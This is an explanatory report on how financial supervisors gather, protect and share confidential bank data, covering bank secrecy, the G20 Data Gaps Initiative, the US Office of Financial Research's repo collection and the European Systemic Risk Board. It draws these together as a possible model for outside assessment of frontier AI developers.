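# Confidential data sharing among financial regulators as a model for assessing frontier AI

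## How bank secrecy and public warnings coexist, and why AI assessors are interested

A few private firms hold the evidence on some dangers to the public. When a large bank fails, it harms depositors, borrowers and other banks, but outsiders cannot read the bank's records that would show trouble early, such as loan files, trading positions and internal risk reports. Artificial intelligence now has a similar problem. A small number of developers train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of recent United Nations findings, notes that the companies building the technology conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. Outside scientists work at a disadvantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, pointed out that emphasising peer-reviewed research brings rigour but excludes the most current proprietary information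 that AI companies hold.

Governments addressed the banking problem with supervisors, public authorities that examine individual banks and can order them to change. Their staff read banks' confidential information and say little in public about any one bank, but still contribute to published judgements about how safe banks are. Someone assessing AI might want to copy this approach if it works in banking and would also work for AI.

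### National supervisors and four international bodies

Bank supervision is mostly national. The United States splits it among several agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks.

Four international bodies matter here. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets global minimum standards for banks. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and standard-setters to look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate the response. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) acts as a bank for central banks, gives them a forum for cooperation and houses the secretariats of the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board. The International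 Monetary Fund (IMF), better known for lending to governments, also reviews the stability of countries' financial systems.

The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board have no power over banks. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. The *Charter* also provides that members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into their own law. The Financial Stability Board's (2012) charter states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

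*Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a scholarly chapter, describes a committee that has no legal personality, yet whose standards countries widely write into domestic law, even when they are not members. The standards are enforced in the members' home countries, where a national authority can make a bank comply.

### Why banks' files stay secret

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at once and lends the money to borrowers who repay over years, so it cannot pay all its depositors on the same day. If depositors learn that examiners doubt a bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the bank has to sell assets quickly and at a loss to pay them. A bank that might have recovered can fail because of the warning. In a proposal to rewrite its disclosure rules, the OCC (2026) said that careless release may drive away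 customers, investors and business partners and lead to a run.

Secrecy also protects banks from their competitors. US Senator Hagerty, who urges the agencies to reform their secrecy rules, concedes that examiners often review proprietary business information and sensitive risk-management material (Hagerty, 2026). A rival that saw the file could learn how the bank prices its loans or where it is short of cash. The files also contain private information about borrowers, who never agreed to its publication. To judge a loan, an examiner looks at the borrower's income, debts and collateral.

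Supervisors and judges also rely heavily on the argument that secrecy encourages candour. An examiner needs the bank's staff to explain its documents and to volunteer problems that the documents leave out. In *United States v. Provident National Bank* (1966), the court read the confidential part of some examination reports in private and refused to order its release. The court found that this part contained no new facts, only the examiner's candid opinions of the bank, and reasoned that banks feel free to "tell all" because the system rests on mutual confidence.

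Examiners have to be frank with banks too. Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017), a law firm's briefing, quotes a 1992 appeals court ruling on the need for bank managers to be forthcoming and for examiners to be frank about their concerns. An examiner who expects a criticism to be published will probably soften it.

American courts built a rule on this reasoning, the bank examination privilege. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* traces its modern form to cases in the 1990s and describes a compromise in which courts protect examiners' opinions but acknowledge that litigants may legitimately need the records. Dorsey recounts one case in which a trial court thought regulators had given up the privilege by sending the report to the bank it concerned. The appeals court disagreed, calling that step "a fundamental part of the regulatory process." A supervisor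 can therefore tell a firm about its problems without giving up the privilege.

The argument that secrecy makes bankers more candid with supervisors is harder to assess than the argument that it prevents runs, because runs are visible and nobody can count the admissions that bankers would have withheld under looser rules. The banks and supervisors who make the candour argument also benefit from secrecy, which spares banks embarrassment and supervisors blame for what they missed. The argument is still plausible, because an examiner who has lost the staff's cooperation must know in advance which documents to ask for.

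Holding banks' secrets also makes a supervisor a target for thieves. In July 2026 the three US agencies set out tighter procedures for the most sensitive material, such as reading it at the bank without copying it onto agency systems (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). They also promised to notify a bank of any material breach within 72 hours of discovery, unless the law prevents it.

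### Why the public still needs conclusions

Depositors and investors need some account of how safe banks are to decide where to put their money. Legislators need it to decide whether the rules are strict enough, and taxpayers need it because they may end up paying for a rescue. Secrecy can protect a weak bank from panic, but it can also leave a sound bank unable to disprove a rumour. In discussing the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2019), an earlier edition of its benchmark for supervisors, linked disclosure to confidence, since market participants who understand a bank's risks are less uncertain about its strength. The fear of runs is therefore a reason to publish information as well as to withhold it.

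Confidentiality can also shield supervisors from scrutiny. In *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, Tahyar (2018) called the scope of this "shadow regulatory system" untenable and argued for more openness to check regulators' discretion. Tahyar is a lawyer at Davis Polk, a large New York firm, but the OCC itself now also holds that its current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and too little on public confidence and its own accountability.

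The OCC's proposal concerns confidential supervisory information, which is roughly what a supervisor learns or concludes about a bank and may not lawfully publish or pass on except under set conditions. Banks could share this information without asking first in six situations, and the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the heightened protection could lapse after 25 years. The FDIC has proposed similar changes, and comments on both proposals closed on October 5, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The public may gain less than the talk of accountability suggests, because the OCC's examples include merger negotiations and the hiring of a senior executive, and material shared for those purposes would still not be made public.

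### Four uses of the same secrets

Bank secrecy and public warnings can coexist because authorities use confidential bank data for several purposes, and informing the public is only one of them.

Supervisors collect most of the data to supervise individual firms. Under the current edition of the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), a supervisor has access to a bank's premises, senior executives and board, and can obtain the information it needs about the bank's parent company, wherever that information is. If the bank behaves unsafely, the supervisor can demand corrections, impose sanctions or revoke the licence, and it does not have to publish anything to use any of these powers.

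Authorities also share data with one another, because a bank that operates in five countries has supervisors in all five and each sees only part of the bank. Under the Core Principles, a supervisor must take reasonable steps before handing over confidential information to determine that the recipient will use it only for supervision and keep it secret. The recipient needs the sender's permission to pass the information on, and must resist outside demands for it unless they come as a court order or a mandate from a legislature.

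The Basel Committee sets rules for banks but does not examine them. Before it fixes a requirement, it needs to know how the requirement would affect real banks, and its public rules therefore rest partly on private figures. The Committee has to publish draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days, so critics can challenge a rule without having seen all the figures behind it.

Informing the public is arguably the hardest of these jobs, because readers have to accept a conclusion whose evidence they cannot inspect. One method is to leave out the banks' names. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) describes a twice-yearly report that includes themes and findings from the Federal Reserve's examinations, some of them from reviews of one topic across several banks. A reader can learn that many banks handle some risk badly without learning which banks. Another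 method is to combine several firms' figures so that no single firm's value shows. Banks also publish a good deal under their own names. The Basel Committee's *Principle 28* (2024) makes it the supervisor's task to see that banks regularly release information that fairly reflects their financial condition.

### One bank and the whole system

A banking system can be in danger even when every bank in it passes its examination. Suppose ten banks hold the same bond, and each plans to sell its holding if it needs cash. Each bank's examiner calculates that the sale would lower the bond's price by 1 percent and accepts the plan. If all ten banks need cash in the same week, the price might fall by 10 percent or more, causing all ten plans to fail. Each examiner did the job correctly, but only someone who compared all ten plans could have seen that their similarity was the danger.

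This is systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system rather than staying within one firm. Specialists call supervision of single banks microprudential and supervision of the whole system macroprudential. The 2019 edition of the Core Principles treated the two as complementary, a lesson of the crisis. It called on supervisors to give the authorities responsible for financial stability, where appropriate, data on individual banks, figures for the sector and aggregate trends. The eighth principle of the 2024 edition likewise calls on supervisors to identify and address risks from the banking system as a whole as well as from single banks.

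Examining one bank and monitoring the whole system require different data. An examiner at one bank can investigate a suspicion using whatever records that bank keeps. Someone monitoring the system needs every large bank to answer the same question in the same format, and needs to know who owes money to whom. In 2008, authorities had to piece together those debts while firms were already failing. Data from one country's banks may still not be enough if some of the ten files are abroad.

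### The AI bodies and the gap beneath them

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 experts report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The International AI Safety Report is a separate international review of the science. The British science ministry, DSIT, released its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

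The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bank supervisors face a milder form of this dilemma, and they partly address it by seeing the evidence early and in private, while it is still too uncertain to publish.

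Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research. It therefore does the last of the four jobs, informing the public, without a supervisor beneath it that has already obtained the files. What it learns beyond published work depends largely on what developers choose to show it.

Compulsion would have to come from governments, as it does in banking, but very few could impose it on AI developers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the panel found the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, and that companies based in those two countries build most frontier models.

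Only some of the reasons for bank secrecy apply to AI. A published warning about an AI model does not cause a run on deposits, though it could point attackers to a weakness. Concerns about trade secrets and candour look much the same in both fields, as do concerns about conflicts of interest. Oweke counts four of the panel's forty experts whose main posts are at large US technology companies. Such a panel would need firm rules before it saw files from those companies' competitors.

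One can test any arrangement for judging private evidence, in either field, by asking five questions.

- Who can compel the data? For banks it is the national supervisor, who can take away a licence.
- Who sees them? In banking, the examiners do, and other authorities may if they accept the conditions on use and secrecy.
- What does the assessor publish? It may be a figure for a named firm, an aggregate, a list of themes or nothing.
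- Who can check it? The IMF and the World Bank measure countries' supervision against the Core Principles, but the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* makes clear that these assessments are voluntary for every country.
- What happens when the conclusion is wrong? False reassurance leaves people's money in a failing bank, and a false alarm can bring down a sound one. The Core Principles disclaim any assurance that banks will not fail. They protect supervisors from lawsuits over mistakes made in good faith, and they also require that supervisors answer publicly for how they do the job.

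## Working out which data are missing: the G20 Data Gaps Initiative

Supervisors must identify the data they lack before they can request them. During the 2008 crisis, authorities found that some of the figures they needed did not exist, and that others arrived late or were not comparable between countries. The Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, responded with the Data Gaps Initiative, which lists missing statistics, assigns each one to a named body and reports on progress every year. Since 2009, the initiative has been good at identifying gaps and writing methods, but progress has been much slower where the missing figures are in private firms' confidential records.

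### How a crisis became twenty recommendations

In April 2009 a G20 working group asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to explore what information was missing. Staff at the two bodies started with data users, inviting experts on financial stability and statistics to Washington in July. They asked the experts which gaps had mattered most in the build-up to the crisis, according to the IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference* (2009). The answers informed the twenty recommendations in *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), which the IMF and FSB published that October.

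The staff argued that poor statistics had made the crisis harder to handle, not that they had caused it. Trouble broke out in areas that existing sources barely covered, such as complex securities and debts between institutions in different countries. In some emerging markets, the authorities did not know that local firms had taken on large exchange-rate risks, because the firms had booked the contracts abroad. Officials also lacked information on "crowded trades", the problem of the ten banks that all planned to sell the same bond. Sometimes the data existed but officials did not know about them.

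Nearly every recommendation named the body that had to act. These five give an idea of the range:

| Missing information | Body responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable indicators of banks' health | IMF | Persuade more countries, including all G20 members, to publish them |
| Who bears the risk in credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default | BIS and a committee of central banks | Improve the coverage of the statistics |
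| Exposures of the largest global institutions | FSB, consulting the IMF | Draft a common reporting template by the end of 2010 |
| Governments' and public bodies' debts | World Bank, with the IMF | Launch a database in 2010 |
| International exposures of large non-bank firms | A group of international statistical agencies | Revisit an earlier proposal to study whether a template was feasible |

The tasks differ considerably in ambition. The World Bank had to launch something within about a year, while the agencies in the last row had to reconsider studying whether something was possible. The staff nevertheless put cross-border data on non-banks among their three top priorities for new work. The other two were system-wide measures of leverage (investing with borrowed money) and short-term funding, and the links between the largest institutions.

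The first recommendation required the staff to report back by June 2010 with an action plan and a timetable, and every year after that. Finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed all the recommendations in November 2009, as the IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the High-Level Conference* (2010) records. Countries take part voluntarily, so the yearly report to those ministers is the main pressure on a government that does nothing.

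### Three phases and the meaning of "completed"

The IMF's web page *About the Data Gaps Initiative* describes the first phase as successfully concluded in September 2015. Much of that phase was groundwork. IMF and FSB staff, in their closing report on the second phase, described the first as concentrating on concepts, along with improvements to some statistics. It also produced some new data, including figures on what the largest banks owe one another. Authorities began to collect and pool these figures in March 2013, before an announcement by the FSB (2013).

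The second phase, which ran from 2016 to 2021, also had 20 recommendations and aimed to produce a regular flow of timely and reliable statistics, according to the IMF's *G20 DGI progress reports and other documents*. The IFC's *Guidance Note 3* (2023), written for a network of central bank statisticians, recounts that governments were also encouraged to share more detailed data, if necessary by revisiting their confidentiality rules. A-Team Insight's *FSB and IMF Report on G20 Data Gaps Initiative* noted that some recommendations would miss the deadline at the end of 2021. In June 2022, the FSB (2022) and the IMF announced that the phase was complete and reported significant progress. More than three years later, though, the IMF was still publishing updates on how countries were carrying out the recommendations, so the phase had evidently ended before every country had the data.

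By then the G20 had turned to other subjects. The third phase, which G20 leaders welcomed in November 2022 and which should end in 2027, has 14 recommendations, none of them about hedge funds or the debts between banks. Seven concern climate and energy, two the distribution of household income and wealth, and three financial technology, including digital money. The other two deal with data sharing and with statisticians' access to records that companies and government departments hold.

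The IMF's progress report *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (October 2025) scores 25 economies on the first twelve recommendations, for a total of 300 gaps to close. By August 2025 the economies had closed 38 of them, or 12.7 percent. They were working on another 187, had set aside 70 as not an immediate priority, and considered 5 irrelevant. Fourteen economies had finished the recommendation on energy accounts, the most for any recommendation. Five recommendations, including the one on digital money, remained unfinished in every economy.

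Even these scores need some care, because the economies mostly grade themselves. A gap counts as closed when the data are on an official government website, which is a reasonable test, and the scorers downgraded South Korea and the European Union for publishing household figures too late. But "being addressed" can mean that a government only plans to start a programme. For the carbon footprint of foreign investment, the table marks five economies as finished because they supplied the inputs, although the experts still had to estimate the footprints.

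Governments attributed the delays to too few staff and poor access to private, administrative and regulatory data. Some statistical offices were still waiting for memoranda of understanding (written arrangements for sharing information) with other institutions in their own country, so secrecy between nations is only part of the problem.

The indicators of banks' health in the table above took about a decade to get from diagnosis to usable figures. The IMF began work on them after the financial crises of the 1990s and started to publish them regularly in July 2009, when the next crisis had already happened. They covered 45 economies, only 14 of them in the G20. IMF staff later judged that some of the indicators had foreshadowed the crisis well and others less well, so earlier and wider publication might have been of some use.

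Work on digital money has moved faster, although statisticians had to start with definitions. The recommendation dates from November 2022, and work on the third phase began in earnest in 2023. Experts designed three quarterly reporting forms, one each for central bank digital currencies, issuers of stablecoins (privately issued tokens meant to hold a steady value), and firms that hold crypto assets for customers. Countries tried out the forms between July 15 and November 15, 2025, and the IMF expected to release the results in 2026. Reaching a trial in about three years is respectable for international statistics, but the market for digital money can change completely in that time.

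### Hedge fund borrowing, a gap first named in 1998

In October 1998 the G22, a forerunner of the G20, recommended a working party on how to compile and publish data on the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds (private investment funds that often borrow heavily) and other institutional investors. Nothing came of the recommendation, as the IMF and FSB staff acknowledged when they revived it, and the statistical agencies had to revisit it in 2009.

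By early 2026 the funds held about $13 trillion in gross assets, up from about $4 trillion in 2013, according to IMF figures in *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026). Non-bank finance as a whole, which also includes insurers and pension funds, makes up 51 percent of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026).

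Much of the worry concerns the basis trade. A fund buys government bonds, sells futures contracts on them and profits from the difference between the two prices. The difference is small, so the fund borrows heavily to make the trade worthwhile. It usually borrows through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which it sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price. A repo is in effect a loan secured on the bond, and regulators classify it as a type of securities financing transaction.

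Authorities have estimates of total repo borrowing. The FSB put hedge funds' repo borrowing at $3 trillion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leveraged Bond Trades Need More Scrutiny for Risk, FSB Warns* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns of financial stability challenges in repo markets* (2026) gives the FSB's estimate for all repos backed by government bonds, about $16 trillion at the end of 2024. But authorities often cannot see a single fund's total position. Suppose a fund has $2 billion of its own money and borrows $10 billion from each of four banks. Each bank sees a debt of five times the fund's own money, but the fund owes twenty times its own money in total, and a 5 percent loss on its holdings would wipe it out. If the fund is in the Cayman Islands and the four banks answer to different supervisors, there may be no authority that can add up the loans.

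The FSB (2025) published a plan to deal with this in July 2025. It set up a Nonbank Data Task Force under Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and grouped the problems into four kinds: whether data exist and firms report them, how good the data are, how authorities use them, and whether authorities can share them. The task force would test its ideas on leveraged trades in government bonds and report by mid-2026. In October 2025, Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025) still listed the collection and sharing of data on securities financing among the key gaps in the G20's financial reforms.

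The FSB missed its date. *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026), a trade site's account of a Bloomberg story, reports that by November 2026 the FSB was preparing a public consultation on how to gather the data. FSB consultations usually last 60 days, so the work will run into 2027, which is 29 years after the first recommendation.

Legal restrictions and inconsistent definitions held up the recent work. Bloomberg's sources cited inconsistent definitions and restrictions on sharing data across borders, while an FSB spokesperson cited the availability and quality of data and legal limits on collecting and sharing them. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, also cited data-sharing rules. None of them mentioned cost, although new reporting costs money.

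Law is probably the harder of the two obstacles. A committee can settle what counts as leverage, as the digital money experts settled their definitions in under three years, but it cannot change what a national regulator may lawfully collect or send abroad. The second phase encouraged countries to revisit their confidentiality rules, but this evidently did not remove those limits. The FSB's aims are cautious too, since the task force was to explore "whether and how" authorities could share information, which is not much bolder than the 1998 wording.

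### Whether a gap list can find a new danger

An obvious objection to this method is that if officials ask experts which data they lacked before the last crisis, the experts will list data that would have helped in that crisis. The next one may start somewhere else, where the new statistics will show nothing unusual.

The FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), a consultation on reporting by large banks, asked what information had been missing during the crisis, and whether any other data were worth collecting even though the crisis had not exposed their absence. The second question was the right one to ask, but the five areas of risk that shaped the proposal all came from the crisis and the government debt troubles that followed it. The paper also conceded that nobody can know whether better data would have changed what policymakers did.

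The history of the hedge fund gap complicates the objection. The 1998 recommendation also covered investment banks, and ten years later the failure of one of them, Lehman Brothers, turned an already bad year into a global panic. Officials reviewing the troubles of the 1990s had identified a gap that mattered in the next crisis, perhaps because heavy borrowing tends to be dangerous wherever it occurs. Their list of missing data was good enough, but nobody collected the data on it.

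Advocates of the initiative reply that changing markets inevitably create gaps, so updating the list regularly matters more than foresight. The third phase partly supports this, since officials began to measure digital money before it had caused a financial crisis. In its work programme, the FSB also planned to examine private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) during 2026. After the 2009 conference, the IMF (2009) likewise urged a focus on indicators that are more useful as early warnings.

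Advocates also argue that broad, regular statistics help with shocks that nobody predicted. According to A-Team Insight, the IMF and FSB said the initiative had helped policymakers follow the effects of the Covid pandemic. This is plausible, because figures on household and company debts are useful whatever the cause of a recession, but the claim comes from the bodies that run the programme.

Some of the 2009 recommendations did not depend on predicting the next crisis. One asked statisticians to publish ranges and quartiles alongside averages. Suppose nine banks have capital ratios (loss-absorbing funds divided by risk-weighted assets) of 13 percent and a tenth has 3 percent. The average of 12 percent looks healthy, and only the range shows that one bank is in trouble, whatever the reason. The staff also wanted more "soft signals", such as whether lenders were relaxing their standards.

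A list still cannot include a dataset that nobody has thought of. A similar list for AI would have the same limit, and AI changes faster than banking. The practical remedy is to add new items quickly. Participants at a 2025 conference in Cape Town discussed a more flexible way to do this and the danger of "initiative fatigue" among the statisticians who would do the work. The IMF and its partner agencies agreed to present a procedure to ministers in the 2026 progress report.

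## Getting the power to demand data: the Office of Financial Research and the European Systemic Risk Board

Authorities that have listed the data they lack still need the legal right to collect them. After 2008, the United States and the European Union each created a body to look for systemic risk across the whole financial system. The US Office of Financial Research can order a financial company to send it reports. The European Systemic Risk Board can only ask other public authorities for data, and normally has to accept aggregates instead of figures for individual firms. The American design has produced better data, although the government has since cut the office that collects them.

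### What the Office of Financial Research can demand

Congress created the Office in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law to come out of the crisis. The Office is part of the Treasury and works for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system. It does not supervise anyone, so if it finds a dangerous build-up of debt, it can tell the Council and Congress but cannot order a firm to borrow less.

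The Office can get data from other regulators, through reporting rules it writes, or by subpoena. The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* requires the Office to coordinate with a company's regulator before demanding a report from the company, and to rely "whenever possible" on information the regulator already has. If that information is not enough, the Office can require reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens the country's financial stability.

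The director can also subpoena data, but *12 USC 5343* requires the director to first find in writing that the Office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator. If the company still refuses, a federal court can order it to comply and punish disobedience as contempt.

The Office regularly uses other regulators' data and has written two reporting rules for the repo market. It is unclear whether the Office has ever issued a subpoena, but the power could help even if unused, because a firm that expects to lose in court has a reason to cooperate early.

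### The bilateral repo collection

In part of the US market for repos (loans secured on bonds), a clearing house stands between lender and borrower and takes on the risk that either fails to pay. In another part, a custodian bank manages the bonds. In both parts, one institution has the records of many trades, so authorities can get them from there. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects the custodian's data, and the Office collects the clearing house's under a 2019 rule.

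The remaining trades, known as non-centrally cleared bilateral repo (NCCBR), are private deals between two firms with neither a clearing house nor a custodian. Hedge funds do much of their borrowing through these trades, but until recently regulators had no record of the individual transactions. The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), the rule that closed this gap, cites the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which failed in 1998. The fund had repo trades with 75 firms, many of which reportedly did not know how much it owed in total.

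The Council called for a permanent repo collection in 2016. Repo rates spiked in September 2019, and trouble in the market for government bonds spread to repo in March 2020. Both times, the authorities could not see a substantial part of the trading. Nine dealers volunteered data for a pilot in June 2022. The Office proposed a rule in January 2023 and adopted the final version in May 2024.

Companies have to report if they have at least $10 billion outstanding in these trades. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*, brokers and dealers began daily reporting in December 2024 and other financial companies in July 2025. Each company sends a file by 11 a.m. on the next business day. The file has 32 data items, including the other party, the interest rate, the length of the loan and the collateral. The Office expected about 40 brokers and dealers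 to report at first, and expected the collection to capture more than 90 percent of trading by volume.

The Office received more than 30 comment letters during the consultation, and most supported the collection. It gave companies more time and dropped a question about netting (setting debts against each other) because companies said they could not answer it consistently. It rightly refused to limit the collection to loans secured on US government bonds, which turned out to back only about 62 percent of the lending in this part of the market.

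The new data put the whole US repo market at $12.6 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025, including $5.0 trillion in private two-party trades, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025). In 2022 the Office had estimated the private part at more than $2 trillion. The headline in the trade publication Risk.net, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, probably overstates the surprise. About $1.3 trillion of these trades are in foreign currencies, according to the Office's *Sizing the U.S. Cross-Border Repo Market* (2026), and most of those were added only when the second group of companies started reporting. The total for the whole market was about $700 billion above earlier estimates, a large error but a smaller one than the headline suggests.

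The details of individual trades have been more useful than the market total. The Office of Financial Research (2026) found that about $2.1 trillion of repo, or 16.6 percent of the market, is between companies in the same group. Treating this as ordinary lending overstates how much separate firms owe one another. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) uses the combined data to show which kinds of institution lend more than they borrow.

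Daily data can also show behaviour that a yearly snapshot would miss. US regulators want more repos that use government bonds to go through a clearing house. The Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026) tracked the share of these repos that were cleared at global systemically important banks, whose failure would damage the world financial system. The share rose to 55 percent in December 2025 and fell back to about 45 percent, roughly its September level. These banks' extra capital requirement depends on their position on December 31, and clearing more repos can lower the requirement. The Office says only that the rise may reflect this incentive, but other banks, which do not face the requirement, increased their clearing steadily over the same period.

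The Office can share the data with the Council and its member agencies, which must protect the data at least as well as the Office does and need the Council's permission to pass it on. The Office has promised never to publish the raw data and releases only anonymised, combined or masked figures to the public.

### An office with its own income and few staff

The Office does not depend on Congress for a yearly budget, because fees on large financial companies, mainly banks with at least $250 billion in assets, cover its costs. This has not protected it. The Treasury Secretary sets the fees with the Council's approval, and the Office told its staff that the Treasury's decision to shrink its budget made layoffs necessary. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* gives these figures for US fiscal years, which begin in October:

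| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time posts | Posts in the Data Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $100.5 million | 189 | 29 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 | 10 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 | 10 |

Nearly all of the fall in 2027 comes from the end of one-off costs such as severance pay, so it does not mean another round of cuts. The Office has also closed a computing platform it built for all the Council's agencies to analyse data together.

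In August 2018, during President Trump's first term, the Office had already told around 40 employees that they would lose their jobs, as Schroeder (2018) reported for Reuters. It slowly rebuilt its staff under President Biden. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* notes that Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills against it in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have ended the Office's funding, according to Risk.net's *Saved by the Byrd?*. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, found that the provision could not go into that kind of bill. The Risk.net article also says that the financial world dislikes the Office's data powers.

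In late 2026 the Office still has its legal powers and its duty to run a data centre and a research centre. Staff told Government Executive, in *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026), that the data team was down to a few people and that the administration had tried to limit what the Office published. The Office still published at least four analyses of the repo data between March and August 2026. But the Data Center has only ten people to handle a daily collection from dozens of companies, so errors in the files may go unnoticed for longer.

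### How the European Systemic Risk Board gets data

The European Systemic Risk Board, based in Frankfurt, covers banks, insurers, investment funds and markets across the EU. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it, and the heads of national central banks hold most of the votes on its General Board, which takes the decisions. It works with three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) sets the order in which the Board has to look for data:

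1. It checks the statistics that EU statisticians and central banks already produce.
2. It asks the three EU authorities, as a rule for aggregates.
3. If they do not have the data or take too long, it asks central banks, national supervisors or national statistics offices.
4. If the data are still unavailable, it asks the member state.

The Board cannot ask a firm for data directly. It can ask the authorities for data on an individual firm, but it has to explain why those data matter to the whole system and why it needs them under current market conditions. If the data come from supervision, it must also consult the relevant EU authority, which can return the request and ask for a better justification. The authority can delay the request this way but cannot veto it, because once the Board has supplied the further justification, whoever holds the data must hand them over, provided they have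 legal access to them.

Asking for aggregates first means that fewer people see each firm's secrets and firms do not have to report the same figures twice. Many questions also do not need firm-level data. Total bank lending against property, for example, is enough to show a credit boom.

The rule works badly when the danger lies in how the debts are distributed. Suppose European banks lend €400 billion to hedge funds. The total is the same whether a hundred funds owe €4 billion each or one fund owes €100 billion of it, spread across ten banks. The Board would need firm-level data to tell the difference, but to get the data it has to explain why a particular firm matters, which it may not know until it has seen them. A supervisor could tell the Board which firm to ask about, but only if the supervisor had already found the problem.

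The ECB has called for Article 15 to be less restrictive about firm-level data, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The European Union amended the article in 2025, but mainly to help the Board pass information to others. The Board now has to share data with other authorities that have a legal right to them, and may give researchers anonymised data if the authority that first obtained them agrees. It must also report by November 2027 on the remaining legal obstacles to sharing. The Board must still justify its requests for firm-level data.

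### Warnings without binding force

When the Board finds a serious risk, it can issue a warning and add a recommendation that sets out what to do and by when. It usually addresses these to governments or supervisors, and it cannot compel any of them to comply. But the recipient of a recommendation must "act or explain". It must tell the Board, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (the member states' ministers) and the European Commission what it has done, and justify any inaction. If the Board finds the explanation inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU authorities. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also invite the Board's chair to discuss the matter.

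The Board decides case by case whether to publish a warning, whereas the IMF and the Financial Stability Board deliver some of their warnings only in private. A simple majority can issue a confidential warning, but publishing one requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The General Board has 37 votes, 27 of which belong to the member states' central banks or similar national authorities. If everyone votes, publication needs 25 votes, so at least 15 would have to come from these national members. The Regulation does not bar a governor from voting on a warning about their own country. Before publishing, the Board must tell the ministers and the recipient, and the recipient has a right to publish a reply.

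These hurdles make sense for a warning that could frighten investors, but they also make publication less likely, because a governor who votes to publish a warning about a neighbouring country may see the next one published about their own.

Austria's housing market shows how slowly the process can work. In November 2016 the Board published warnings to eight countries, including Austria, about their housing markets. Austria at first relied on guidance that did not bind its banks. In February 2022 the Board published a recommendation for binding limits on mortgage lending, and Austria introduced limits that August, almost six years after the warning. The limits lapsed in mid-2025. Austria's own worries about house prices may have mattered as much as the Board's pressure in the decision to introduce them.

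### Which design obtained more useful data

The Office of Financial Research was more successful, finding a market where nobody had records of individual trades and requiring the companies involved to supply them every day. Article 15 would not have allowed the European Board to do this, because no authority had the data to pass on. The Board can get more detailed data where another law already requires firms to report. For example, EU derivatives law gives it access to detailed records of trades.

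The American record has limits too. The full collection came nine years after the Council's request, and the data have not yet been tested in a crisis. They also cover only one kind of borrowing, while the European Board's remit covers the whole financial system. Even so, a body that can request data only from other authorities depends on those authorities having the data, and very few governments can yet compel frontier AI developers to provide any.

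Critics argue that such bodies are weak because they depend on the agencies they are meant to watch, which is largely fair for the European Board. National supervisors hold much of the data it needs and receive many of its recommendations, and central bank governors decide whether to tell the public about a problem. Defenders can reply that governors know their own banking systems and are more likely to listen to colleagues than to outsiders. The Regulation also forbids members to take instructions from any government. That probably helps a private warning be taken seriously, but does little for a public one that embarrasses several governors at once.

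The criticism fits the American office less well. The Office had to consult other regulators, but this did not stop the repo collection. The Council on which those regulators sit had asked for the collection because they lacked the data. The damage came from the Treasury, which controls the Office's budget.

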